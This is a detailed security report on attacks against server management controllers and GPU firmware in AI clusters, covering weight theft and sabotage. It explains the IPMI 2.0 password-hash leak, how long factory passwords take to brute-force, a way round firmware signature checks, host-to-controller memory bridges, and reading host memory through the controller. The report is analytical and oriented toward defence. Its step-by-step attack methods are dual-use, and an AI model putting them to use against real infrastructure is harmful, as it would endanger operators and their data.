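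With a single login, an intruder can use the controller's remote screen, keyboard, power switch and boot media. They can attach their own disk image as a virtual USB drive, restart the server from it and work at the console. Secure Boot still checks the image's boot loader, but ordinary Linux installers carry signatures that many servers accept. The intruder may also be able to open the UEFI setup menu from the console and switch Secure Boot off.

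Encrypted disks are better protected, since the TPM or a key server can withhold the key. Sabotage is easier than theft, because an attacker who has the passwords needs no skill to switch off a cluster in the middle of a training run.

Even an account with limited privileges can be enough for an attacker. IPMI, the older of the two standard protocols for sending commands to a controller (the newer is Redfish), gives each account a privilege level. Moore read the required levels out of many manufacturers' firmware. In 25 of 26 product entries, an operator account, one step below administrator, could choose the boot device. In 19 of 22, the text console required only the lowest level. Moore cautions that a device may enforce different levels from those written in its firmware.

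### How attackers reach a controller

Many controllers are on the internet by accident. Network World explains that many servers have one physical network port, which they share with the controller. If the controller's settings reset, it can request a new address from whatever network the cable is plugged into, and that network may be public. "It's usually because someone messed up and DHCP'd the wrong NIC," Moore said (DHCP is the system that assigns network addresses, and a NIC is a network card).

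A shared port is a problem even without a reset, because the controller is behind rules written for the server. If the controller has a separate port, network staff can write strict rules for it alone.

Controllers in a cluster are designed to be reachable over the network so that administrators can restart thousands of machines remotely. Installation software and administrators' computers need a connection to the controllers, and an intruder who takes over either one gains that connection. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to set up physical servers. Ironic needs access to the servers' controllers, and the flaw let a user with permission to deploy a server also send raw commands to its controller.

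An intruder can also reach the controller from the server's own operating system. Administrators can manage the controller from Linux through an internal channel, and on OpenBMC, an open-source controller system, commands sent this way get administrator rights without a password. An intruder with root can therefore create their own account on the controller. Every customer of a bare-metal cloud, which rents out whole physical servers, has root, so providers disable the channel, according to Moore.

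Cloudflare, which runs data centres around the world, says that separating its management networks from other traffic is standard practice. It also found vulnerable firmware on some of its controllers and deployed a fix from the manufacturer, Quanta. Both measures are useful, because a separate network does not protect one controller from an intruder who has already reached another on the same network.

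### The IPMI 2.0 password flaw

Anyone who can reach a controller over IPMI 2.0 may be able to work out its password without attempting to log in. The flaw, CVE-2013-4786, is in the protocol itself, which dates from 2004. The normal login has four steps:

1. The caller asks to open a session, and the two sides agree on a method.
2. The caller sends a random number and the name of an account.
3. The controller replies with its own random number and a value computed from the account's password.
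4. The caller sends back a similar value to prove that it knows the password too.

An attacker stops after the third step. In simplified form, the value they receive is:

value = HMAC(password, session numbers, random numbers, controller's ID, privilege level, account name)

HMAC is a function that produces a fingerprint of data using a secret key, here the password. The attacker knows everything else in the brackets, so they can guess a password, compute the value on their own computer and check whether it matches, as many times as they like. The controller doesn't record any failed logins or lock the account, because the attacker never tries to log in.

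The administrator's software uses the value to check that it has reached the right controller, so removing it would break the protocol. According to a Dell advisory cited by The Hacker News, the problem is inherent in the specification and there is no patch. Operators can switch IPMI off or choose a password too long to guess.

The design also requires the controller to store passwords in a recoverable form, because the calculation uses the actual password. Moore found that Supermicro encrypts the stored passwords with a key built into its public firmware, so one key decrypts the password files of a whole product family. Lenovo keeps a separate key in a security chip on each board, which is much safer.

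Dan Farmer, a security researcher, publicised the problem in 2013 along with a worse one. Rapid7 (2013) reports that controllers from HP, Dell and Supermicro had an IPMI option that accepted any password. About half of the internet addresses that answered IPMI in Moore's 2026 scan still offered this option, but only 697 completed a session with it. Operators can switch this option off, unlike the password leak.

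### Guessing a factory password

Supermicro used to ship every controller with the same password. To comply with a Californian law, it now prints a different one on each server's chassis, made of exactly ten capital letters. The number of possibilities is:

26^10 = 141,167,095,653,376, or about 141 trillion

Lava, an Israeli security company, estimates that eight GPUs could try every possible Supermicro factory password in an hour. That is 39 billion guesses per second, or just under 5 billion per GPU. The estimate is plausible, because Lava also searched all of HPE's eight-character factory passwords in 32 seconds on eight GPUs. At that speed, searching Supermicro's would take roughly half an hour to 45 minutes, depending on how many different characters HPE uses in its passwords.

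The next table applies the one-hour estimate to longer random passwords. The last column assumes 8,000 GPUs, which a large AI company or a state could easily spare. On average, an attacker finds the password halfway through the search.

| Random password | Possibilities | Eight GPUs | 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 capital letters | 141 trillion | 1 hour | 4 seconds |
| 12 capital letters | 95 quadrillion | 28 days | 41 minutes |
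| 10 letters (both cases) and digits | 839 quadrillion | 8 months | 6 hours |
| 14 capital letters | 65 quintillion | 52 years | 19 days |
| 16 letters (both cases) and digits | 5 × 10^28 | 39 billion years | 39 million years |

Supermicro accepted Lava's scenario as plausible and repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup. It also said it would consider longer passwords or more kinds of characters for future hardware, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*. Adding a few characters would help a lot, but not on servers already installed.

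Moore found 694 HPE controllers, at 84 organisations, that still used their factory passwords. At least 269 of them ran the last firmware version that HPE released for their generation, so someone had updated the firmware without changing the password. Nearly all of these controllers were of an older generation, but this is weak evidence that newer ones are better, because Moore searched only all-digit passwords and newer controllers may also use letters.

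### Lava's study

On 6 May 2026 Lava used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to look for controllers that answered IPMI on the public internet. It found 36,872, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. Of the total, 24,650 disclosed a value derived from the password before login. Most of the controllers that responded were made by Supermicro.

The researchers then tested the values against public password lists and factory formats. For 2,340 controllers, the value for a named account, such as an administrator's, matched a password on a public list. Another 6,240 returned a value for an empty account name that matched a weak password.

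The smaller number is more worrying because the named accounts probably belong to administrators. Some controllers respond to an empty account name but give it no privileges, and Lava did not log in to check which ones do this.

For the test most relevant to AI, Lava chose just two machines with neighbouring addresses at a US company that rents out physical GPU servers and permits security testing of its internet-facing systems. Both had current Supermicro boards, and the researchers recovered a factory-format password for each. They reported the problem the same day, and the provider closed the exposure.

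The two machines confirm that the attack works on modern AI hardware, though, as BTW Media points out, the finding can't be generalised to every Supermicro customer. Finding factory passwords on two neighbouring machines also suggests that the provider had no reliable routine for changing them. According to Techzine, Lava also warns that a recovered login often works on several controllers, which is plausible in a cluster where one team set everything up.

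### Moore's scans of the internet and of internal networks

HD Moore, who co-founded the network-scanning company runZero, published a larger study at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026. Moore searched Shodan for 79 types of remote-management device and found 170,869 addresses. A scanner then tried 63 ports on each and identified whatever answered. For comparison, Moore ran the same tests on 130,448 devices inside the corporate networks of runZero customers.

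About 22% of the internet devices in one count were decoys set up to attract attackers. The scanner identified them by signs such as an implausible number of open ports, and did not test them. But Moore kept them in the totals, so the percentages for the internet look better than they should.

Moore's slides contain two counts of the internet devices:

| | Internet, first count | Internet, second count | Internal networks |
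|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 126,151 | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Management controllers | 83,659 | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Answered IPMI | 40,634 | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Disclosed a password-derived value | 24,129 | 23,288 | 61,817 |

Network World uses the second count. A notice for the talk, runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, gives over 140,000 devices and says that three in four internet hosts answering IPMI leak passwords and system data, but the share in the tables is 59% or 46%. The number of leaking controllers varies much less than the percentages. It is between 23,000 and 25,000 in both of Moore's counts and in Lava's study, which is good evidence that the true figure was close to that in mid-2026.

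The share was higher on internal networks, where 85% of the controllers that answered IPMI disclosed a value. Moore thinks survivor bias affects the internet figures. Presumably, attackers or administrators have already dealt with many of the weakest controllers on the internet, while those on private networks have had less attention.

Moore also estimated how many devices an attacker could take over without any password. Based on the second count, known flaws made this possible on 2.0% of devices on the internet and 8.3% of those on internal networks. Adding the flaws the study discovered raised the shares to 22.9% and 29.2%. The gap between these last two figures may not be real, because if the second count contained as many decoys as the first, the internet share among genuine devices would also be about 29%. Moore's DEF CON slides, which also count default and weak passwords, show the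 share rising from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks.

Neither study measured how many of these controllers belong to AI servers. Moore tried to identify the servers behind 87,735 controllers and succeeded for 2,758. Network World reports that some of the affected devices had a million dollars of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password, but gives no count.

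### Finding flaws with language models

Moore rated 23 of the study's 123 confirmed flaws critical or high. Some are in related equipment, such as Eaton's and Lantronix's, rather than in servers' own controllers. By August, the team had drafted 35 advisories for eight manufacturers.

The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, unpacked them and turned the programs back into approximate source code. It used language models for much of the reading, giving the same file to several models and using their agreement to filter out mistakes. It then tried to disprove each suspected vulnerability, tested the remaining ones in emulated controllers or on real hardware, and measured how many devices were exposed. This took about a month and 38 billion tokens, half of them for the large-scale measurements and only 6% for writing exploits.

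In one comparison, eight models searched a single HPE component for 12 known weaknesses. All eight found six of them, but two turned up in only one model's results. Keeping only the findings that several models agree on is a good way to remove false alarms, but it risks discarding real weaknesses.

Moore lists five leads that turned out to be wrong. Three of them had reached a draft advisory, and two had gone to a manufacturer with caveats. The tests on physical hardware covered nine servers from two manufacturers, so the evidence is strongest for those products. For many of the others, the evidence comes from emulation or from reading the code.

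Attackers can use the same method, since manufacturers publish most of this firmware for customers to download. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product lines, including Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC. runZero is withholding the technical details until each disclosure period ends, but it has released a free scanner that can carry out some of the attacks semi-automatically.

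### NVIDIA's study and the OpenBMC flaws

NVIDIA had examined controller firmware earlier, partly to find out whether its own products were vulnerable. Its researchers presented 18 flaws in 2023 and wrote nine working exploits.

The researchers also confirmed that the 2013 password problem could still be exploited. An attacker needs a valid account name, and NVIDIA found that one could be identified by timing the controller's replies, because the response time was measurably different when a name existed. Attackers can usually skip this step on Supermicro's servers, because the company changed its factory passwords but kept the same account name.

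On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let attackers bypass the login, however strong the password, and gain higher privileges. According to Network World, a malformed request during the login makes the controller use a default key from OpenBMC's code in place of the account's password. Anyone can find that key because the code is public.

OpenBMC's users include Google, Intel and Supermicro, which uses it in its newest servers. NVIDIA uses it in its BlueField network cards, which have their own controllers. As with EDK II, one mistake in the shared code can affect many companies' products, and it is not clear which of them have released a fix. The same part of OpenBMC had a login flaw in 2021, CVE-2021-39296, which Google's researchers found and which received the maximum severity score of 10.

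Supermicro had earlier added a special mode with a fixed password to stop controllers from leaking values based on the real one. Network World reports that this fix became a way to bypass the login.

### CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC

Moore advises turning IPMI off and using Redfish instead. This removes the password leak and most of the flaws in the study, but Redfish has serious flaws too. In Moore's first count, 84,765 devices on the internet answered Redfish requests, about twice as many as answered IPMI requests.

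The best-known Redfish flaw is CVE-2024-54085, which Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025. It affects MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. MegaRAC accepts certain requests without a login if they come from the server's own operating system over an internal connection. An attacker on the network could forge one header, a line of information at the start of a web request, to make a request appear to come from inside, and could then create an administrator account.

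Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on servers from HPE, ASUS and ASRock Rack. The HPE server was the Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs and is built for training and running large AI models. This is direct evidence that the flaw existed on AI hardware, but not that anyone attacked such a machine. AMI gave manufacturers a fix in March 2025, and they then had to release their own updates.

On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Moore describes it as the first controller flaw on the list. CISA did not publish who the attackers were, whom they targeted or what they did after getting in. The listing is strong evidence that the flaw was used in real attacks, but it isn't evidence either way about whether AI companies were among the victims.

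Searches of the internet also understate how many servers were at risk. SecurityWeek notes that significantly more could be open to attackers already on the local network or the server itself. Most GPU servers are probably in this group, because their controllers should be on private networks.

Finding flaws in MegaRAC may have become easier in 2021, when its source code leaked after a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx. Eclypsium analysed the leak and published three rounds of research on MegaRAC between 2022 and 2025. Attackers could have studied the same files, although nobody has publicly linked the leak to the exploitation of CVE-2024-54085.

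Other manufacturers' web interfaces have had similar mistakes. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* reports that in 2026 Cisco disclosed CVE-2026-20093, which let an outsider change any user's password on its controllers, including an administrator's. Cisco knew of no attacks using it at the time.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals used controllers to reach Linux servers years before the KEV listing. In 2018 the JungleSec ransomware group got in through IPMI interfaces that still had their default passwords, according to a Network World article reposted on longform.social. The attackers did not need a new flaw or malicious firmware. Moore also calls CVE-2017-12542 the most exploited bug in HPE's controller line.

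Lava found a more recent intrusion during its study. An attacker had put a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller, claiming to have encrypted the server's data and demanding 0.3 bitcoin. The attacker had enough access to edit the page, but may have been bluffing about the encryption, which Help Net Security says nobody has confirmed.

Ransomware groups reveal themselves because they want to be paid, so cases like these are the easiest to find. An intruder who wanted a model's weights would have good reason to log in quietly with a guessed password, which might leave only an ordinary administrator session in the controller's logs. But the intruder could lose access when the operator changes the password, so one planning to stay for months would do better to alter the controller's own firmware.

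## Malicious firmware in the management controller and its reach into the host

At least one group has altered a controller's firmware in real attacks. On 28 December 2021, the Tehran security company Amnpardaz published its analysis of iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's iLO 4 management controller. iLOBleed is the main public example of a controller implant found on victims' machines, and nearly everything known about it comes from Amnpardaz.

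### iLOBleed

The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that Amnpardaz had investigated several break-ins since 2020 in which the attackers hid in the controller to survive reinstalls. The victims were organisations in Iran, but Amnpardaz shared nothing else about them, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*.

The iLO 4 firmware consists of many modules. IT World Canada reports that the attackers added a new one and changed several of the originals.

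The implant prevented its own removal by blocking firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install one, the implant showed the usual success messages and wrote matching log entries. It also found the new version number and displayed it in the web console, so an administrator who checked there would have seen the expected version.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes an infected controller that reported version 2.55 but still had the login page of version 2.30. HPE had changed the page considerably between those versions, and anyone who knew the new design could have spotted the infection. Amnpardaz expected the attackers to correct this oversight, so a normal-looking page is not good evidence that a controller is clean.

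By the time Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers were using it to wipe the servers' disks. They had set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a server would lose its data again after a reinstall. Amnpardaz called the wiping a blatant mistake because it makes an expensive, well-hidden tool easier to find. The Record says the attackers appear to have used the implant only for wiping. But they had full control of the servers, and any earlier spying would have left much less evidence.

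Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the implant. Amnpardaz inferred from the cost of such an attack that a well-resourced group, probably backed by a state, was responsible. SecurityWeek adds that the United States and Israel are suspected of earlier cyberattacks on Iran, but that is not evidence that either was behind this implant.

Earlier public research also weakens the cost argument. Researchers from the French security company Synacktiv, Airbus and Medallia studied iLO 4 in 2018 and released tools for adding a backdoor to its firmware, along with code that exploited a known flaw to install the modified firmware. iLOBleed's developers could have started from that work, although no published analysis shows that they did.

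How the attackers installed the implant is also unknown. HPE (2022) connects it to CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in iLO 4 that the company fixed in 2017, and says the newer iLO 5 is not affected. Eclypsium thinks iLO 5 could be affected if an attacker can downgrade it to an older, vulnerable version. Administrators can block such downgrades on HPE's Gen10 servers, but the setting is off by default, and there is no way to prevent them on earlier servers. The two companies may differ because HPE's statement concerns the implant that Amnpardaz found, while Eclypsium is also considering what a similar one could do.

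Eclypsium searched the internet for HPE controllers after the discovery and counted 7,799 that were exposed, though not necessarily infected. About two thirds were iLO 4, and 44 of the 7,799 had login pages that showed signs of ransomware.

### How an altered update can keep a valid signature

iLO 4 hardware does not check the controller's firmware at start-up. Many newer controllers do, and they also verify the manufacturer's signature before installing an update. Supermicro's controllers verified update signatures, but an altered update could still pass.

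Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, an analysis for Binarly, describes the check in three steps:

1. The controller takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded file.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the regions covered by the signature, and computes one fingerprint of all of them.
3. It uses the key to test whether the signature matches the fingerprint. If it does, the controller installs the file.

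The fingerprint in the second step is:

fingerprint = hash(first signed region followed by second signed region, and so on)

The table is part of the uploaded file, so whoever prepares the file decides what the signature check covers. An attacker can take a genuine update, copy the original contents of one region to unused space elsewhere in the file, point the table there, and put malicious code in the region's old place. The controller hashes the same bytes in the same order, so Supermicro's signature still matches and the attacker doesn't need its private key. At the next start, however, the controller runs the code in the old place.

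NVIDIA's researchers found the first of these flaws. Supermicro then needed three rounds of fixes over more than a year, because Binarly kept finding ways to bypass them. Binarly tested two motherboards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, which use different kinds of table.

| Flaw | Made public | Board tested | What the controller failed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | Whether the table's entries were plausible |
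| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | Whether it was reading the genuine table |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | Whether the table's entries were plausible |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | Whether the signature covered the table itself |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | Whether the signature covered more than a fragment of the table |

Supermicro's first fix limited where a region could start and which regions could count as signed. But the controller used the first table it found, so Binarly placed a second one ahead of the original. The next fix required the table to be in a fixed place. According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), the same update removed the checks from the first fix, and Binarly could rearrange the entries again.

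An attacker normally needs administrator access to the controller to upload a file, which is probably why the two flaws from September 2025 have only medium severity scores, 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 according to The Hacker News (2025). Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another route, tricking a genuine administrator into installing the file.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation of CVE-2025-6198. That assessment dates from the month of disclosure, and Binarly has since released its demonstration files, so it is weak evidence about servers that have not been updated.

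### Binarly's claim about the root of trust

According to Supermicro's documentation, the X13SEM-F has a root of trust for its controller firmware, but Binarly says CVE-2025-6198 bypasses it. To test this, Ivanov changed 512 bytes of the controller's Linux kernel, installed the altered update and watched through the board's debugging pins as the controller ran the changed code.

The attack worked because the start-up check covers only the controller's boot loader, and nothing checks the kernel that the boot loader starts. A customer who expects a root of trust to protect all of the firmware could fairly call this a "bypass", although the hardware did check the boot loader.

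Supermicro confirmed the flaw and fixed it. But when Binarly had earlier found that some Supermicro products used test keys during start-up, the company said that additional logic authenticated the image with production keys. Ivanov argues that the new flaw shows why this additional logic is not enough, since any one of the checks may fail.

Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 updates and concluded that they fix the problem, with two reservations. Supermicro still uses the same signing keys, so the older, vulnerable versions remain validly signed, although other checks now block them. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier ones ran in an isolated environment, so an attacker with root on the controller could potentially bypass the new checks.

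Other manufacturers' updates have weak checks too. Moore found one controller that seemed to rely on a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, and another that read its public key from a file an attacker could replace.

Attackers may not have to replace the firmware. Moore describes a flaw (CVE-2026-65221) in how some controllers restore their settings from a backup. The backup is unsigned, and an attacker can add a file to it that the controller runs as root at every start. A factory reset doesn't remove the file. Moore reproduced this on about four generations of hardware. An operator who compared only the controller's program code with a clean copy could miss the added file.

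### From the host into the controller

Isolating the management network does not protect a controller from an attacker with root on its server. KCS, the internal channel that lets root on the host add controller accounts without a password, can also carry new firmware on many servers. HPE's own version gives a root program on the host full administrator control. Moore notes that HPE ships this as a feature. Amnpardaz warned that attackers could install iLOBleed from the host even if the controller's network cable was unplugged.

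An attacker can also get into the management controller through flaws in its firmware. Eclypsium reported that attackers could exploit some of the flaws it found in AMI's MegaRAC from a compromised host operating system as well as over the network.

Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), which Smith, Jeffery and Stanley made public in January 2019, does not use the controller's commands. It affects chips from ASPEED, which many server makers use for their controllers. These chips contain hardware bridges between the host and the controller's memory. If the bridges are on, root on the host can read and write any address in the controller, including those that control its flash chip.

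An attacker could therefore change the controller's running software or write new firmware directly to the flash. The attack requires no account and produces no traffic on the management network. It also bypasses the signature check on updates because it doesn't use the update process. A root-of-trust chip that checks the flash at the next start could still reject the new firmware.

The controller's firmware can switch off each bridge, but Moore says affected parts continued to ship for years. Moore's Black Hat slides list two older chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, as shipping with the bridges on. In the DEF CON slides, Moore adds the newer AST2600 and says an attacker can later undo the protective settings. The evidence for this addition is harder to judge while Moore withholds the technical details.

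### From the controller into the host

The simplest way to get from the controller into the host is to interfere with start-up. NVIDIA's researchers used a controller's remote console to change the boot loader's settings and got a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot was off on that server, but even if it had been on, it would not have stopped them without a UEFI password.

Some controllers also supply software to the host by design. On Dell servers, the controller presents small virtual disks to the UEFI firmware, and the host runs management programs from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that an attacker who compromised the controller would gain this ability. The attacker would need only a restart to run code on the host, and would not have to attach a suspicious disk image.

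A controller can also interfere with a server that is already running. On AMD servers from six manufacturers, Moore found commands that can change the processor's power limit and slow down its memory. The firmware lists them as available to ordinary users, though a device may enforce a stricter privilege level. An intruder with an ordinary user account might be able to slow a training job, and the slowdown could look like a cooling problem.

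The most powerful route is direct access to the host's memory, which some controllers have over PCIe, as network cards and GPUs do. The best demonstration is Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, in which a researcher installed altered firmware on an iLO 4 controller and connected it to PCILeech, a tool for reading and changing a computer's memory from outside. The tool searched the host's memory for the Linux kernel and loaded a new module into it in 2 minutes and 38 seconds.

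The servers in that study were HPE Gen8 and Gen9 models, which the company began replacing in 2017. Moore lists similar research from 2019 on Dell's controllers. The results on newer hardware are less complete.

### How far Moore's chain gets

Moore aimed to start on the network without a password and finish by running code on the host. The chain has five steps: a session, administrator rights, root on the controller, control of its firmware, and control of the host. The table splits the last step in two because taking over the host at start-up is much easier than taking it over while it is running.

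| Step | Method | Evidence by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No password to a session | Flaws in the login, or memory corruption | Demonstrated on several products |
| Limited account to administrator | Flaws in how the controller tracks sessions | Demonstrated, but often depends on a second flaw |
| Administrator to root on the controller | An altered settings backup, or direct access to the controller's memory | Demonstrated on some products |
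| Root to altered firmware | A weak signature check, or a return to an older version | Partial; Moore calls this step tough |
| Controller to host at start-up | Remote console and virtual disks | Demonstrated by NVIDIA and Moore |
| Controller to the memory of a running host | Direct memory access | Demonstrated on iLO 4; incomplete on ASPEED chips |

An attacker can skip the fourth step because root on the controller may be enough to take over the host. Altered firmware is mainly useful for keeping access.

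Access to host memory, the last row, varies most between chips. On the AST2400 and AST2500, the controller can reach only the first 4 GB of the host's memory, a small part of what a GPU server has. The AST2600, which Supermicro uses in its H13 servers, can write to much higher addresses through another connection but cannot read them. An active IOMMU on the host can further restrict the controller's access. In August, Moore described direct memory access on Supermicro's servers as very close, so it wasn't finished.

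In Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, Moore says that an attacker can now start with no access and reach the host's operating system on most IPMI devices. The study's figures are compatible with this. In the second count, the number of devices that an attacker could take over without a password equals 57% of those that answered IPMI on the internet, and 52% on internal networks. But that number may include some devices that don't use IPMI. It also covers only access to the controllers, and Moore did not try to take over the hosts behind them. Secure Boot, disk encryption and a UEFI password could each stop or complicate that last step on a particular server.

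### What host memory gives a weight thief

An attacker who reads the host's memory does not get the copy of the weights in GPU memory, and neither Synacktiv nor Moore reports reading GPU memory from a management controller.

Host memory may still hold part or all of another copy after the model has loaded, because Linux often keeps recently read files in spare memory. But Synacktiv could read only about 1 MB per second. For a 1 TB model, that means:

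1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Synacktiv blamed some of the delay on its implant's simple design, so a faster implant could shorten it. The attacker would still have to find the right pages of memory and hope that Linux didn't reuse them in the meantime. Sending the data out would take more time.

Keys and passwords are much better targets because they are small. The key that decrypts the stored weights may be in host memory, along with the credentials the server uses to fetch it. An attacker with the key could then copy the encrypted weights from storage by another route. In 2019, researchers used an iLO 4 controller to read the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from the memory of a locked server.

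Writing to host memory is more dangerous than reading it because it can let an attacker load a module into the host's kernel, as Synacktiv did. The attacker then has the same access to the GPUs as someone with root on the host, and can use the controller to restore that access after the operator reinstalls Linux.

An attacker with write-only access to the host's memory through the AST2600 has to guess where to write, and a wrong guess would probably crash the server. But in a cluster of identical machines, the attacker could study one server and use what they learn on others, which makes write-only access more worrying than it sounds. Nobody has published such an attack on a GPU server.

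### Cloudborne and the next customer

Bare-metal customers have root on the servers they rent, so an attacker who rents one might be able to use the host-to-controller paths above to leave malicious firmware in the controller for the next customer.

Eclypsium tested this on IBM's cloud and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a server with a Supermicro motherboard, added an account to the controller, and flipped a single bit inside a comment in the controller's firmware, where the change would have no effect. They then returned the server to IBM and rented the same machine again.

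IBM had removed the extra account from the management controller but had not rewritten its firmware, so the changed bit was still there. A malicious change could have survived in the same way. The controller had also kept its old logs and root password.

IBM rated the problem low severity. Eclypsium disagreed and scored it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. One argument for a lower rating is that an attacker using this method cannot choose who rents the server next. That argument is weaker for a GPU cloud today, where a large share of customers may be AI developers.

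In response, IBM said it would rewrite the firmware of every controller before giving the server to another customer, even if the controller already reported the latest version. It would also erase the controllers' logs and create new passwords. Rewriting them all was sensible because an implant like iLOBleed can display any version number. Eclypsium's single-bit change was not designed to resist removal, but a more capable implant could fake the rewrite if the controller itself carries it out.

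There is little public evidence about what GPU cloud providers do now. Moore says bare-metal providers disable KCS, but that does not close the Pantsdown bridges, so providers also have to make sure the controller's firmware has switched those off.

Lava recovered factory passwords at a GPU provider, which suggests that basic precautions are applied unevenly. In The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), Lava warns that an attacker who moves from one exposed controller to others could put several customers at risk. Eclypsium cites an analysis of one organisation's cloud, where attackers could have used the controllers to take over more than 25,000 virtual machines.

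Researchers could learn more fairly cheaply by repeating Cloudborne at today's GPU providers, with the providers' permission. They would need to read the flash chip directly after the server came back. Until someone does this, a customer who rents a whole GPU server has to rely mostly on the provider's assurance that the previous customer left nothing in the controller.

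## Firmware in GPUs, network cards and drives

Rewriting the management controller's firmware between customers doesn't clean the whole server, because the GPUs, network cards and drives run their own firmware. Of these devices, only drives have a confirmed case of attackers using tools to plant malicious firmware. No public report describes a firmware implant in a GPU or network card on a victim's machine, so the evidence about those devices comes from laboratory work and security notices.

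### How a data-centre GPU checks its firmware

A GPU has thousands of cores for calculations, and a few small processors that start it, manage it and guard its keys. NVIDIA publishes little about these processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied an H100 by recording how NVIDIA's driver communicates with it, then compared the results with the company's patents. Three processors matter most here:

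- The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks firmware that the driver sends.
- The GPU System Processor runs the management program, which sets up the GPU and allocates its resources.
- SEC2, a second security processor, decrypts incoming data and erases memory that programs no longer need.

The driver puts the management program and its small loader in ordinary host memory, where an attacker with root could change them. But the GPU copies each one and then checks NVIDIA's signature on the copy, so changing the original after the check has no effect.

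The GPU can also report which firmware it started. NVIDIA burns a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to create a signing key:

attestation key = function of (secret in the chip, fingerprints of the firmware)

The GPU signs its reports with this key. Each report has 64 records, including fingerprints of firmware and settings. The customer's software compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA. A chain of certificates shows that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

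Outsiders cannot easily confirm how this works inside the chip. NVIDIA attributed the reports to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security because both processors are trusted, but it would matter to an operator judging how serious a flaw in one of them is.

### What an attacker would gain past the check

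Malicious firmware on a GPU's management processor could probably read the model's weights in GPU memory and change the model's results. On an ordinary server, an attacker with root on the host can already do both through the driver. Compromising GPU firmware is more useful to an attacker on servers that use confidential computing, where root on the host should not allow either.

The GPU's security reports should reveal the attack if the attacker gets the GPU to load altered firmware, because the firmware's fingerprint would no longer match NVIDIA's reference value. If the attacker instead exploits a flaw in genuine firmware after it has started, the fingerprints still match, because the GPU took them before the attack. An attacker who controlled the processor that signs the reports might be able to make them show anything. These are inferences from the published design, not demonstrated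 attacks on an H100.

### MOLE and GPUs that don't check

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are used mostly in phones and other small devices. A Mali GPU has a microcontroller that schedules the GPU's work, and the driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from a file.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MOLE*, altered this firmware so that it wrote a test value to memory when the GPU reset. The GPU ran the altered firmware without verifying it. The firmware could also write to memory that a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for sensitive work, was supposed to protect. The researchers then made their code run whenever the GPU received a new task. The code could wait until the GPU had decrypted the protected data and then read it.

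According to *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), the attack can copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second and change an AI model's answers, with almost no slowdown. At 40 MB per second, copying a 4 GB model, which is small enough for a phone, would take 100 seconds. The attacker first needs control of the operating system's kernel.

MOLE does not transfer directly to data-centre GPUs, because it depends on a missing signature check. Lu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's GPUs have a processor that verifies firmware, and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its equivalent of the Mali microcontroller. The demonstration on Mali is not good evidence for Hasan's claim that the attack also affects cloud accelerators. It is better evidence of how much power a GPU's management processor has, and therefore of how important the signature check is.

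Adding a check to Mali would increase the amount of trusted code, which means more places for mistakes. Lu and colleagues count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with 5,000 in the small protection systems they attacked. Hasan proposes checking signatures in a more privileged part of the processor and measured a delay of 1.34 milliseconds, but tested this only in emulation.

A signature check also doesn't catch mistakes in genuine firmware. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in Arm's GPU firmware, CVE-2024-0153, that could give an ordinary user access to all of a device's memory.

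MOLE's altered firmware is a file on the disk, so reinstalling the system would remove it. An attacker who wanted altered firmware to survive a reinstall on an NVIDIA server would have to change the firmware in the GPU's flash memory, which has its own protection.

### Security notices for NVIDIA's AI hardware

NVIDIA has disclosed flaws in the firmware of its data-centre GPUs, though these are less serious than MOLE. The table also includes other devices in NVIDIA's AI systems. HGX is a multi-GPU board that manufacturers build into their own servers, and DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI work.

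| Flaw | Made public | Where it is | Access the attacker needs | Most serious stated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0141 | March 2025 | GPU firmware on Hopper HGX | A customer's access to a GPU | GPU stops working |
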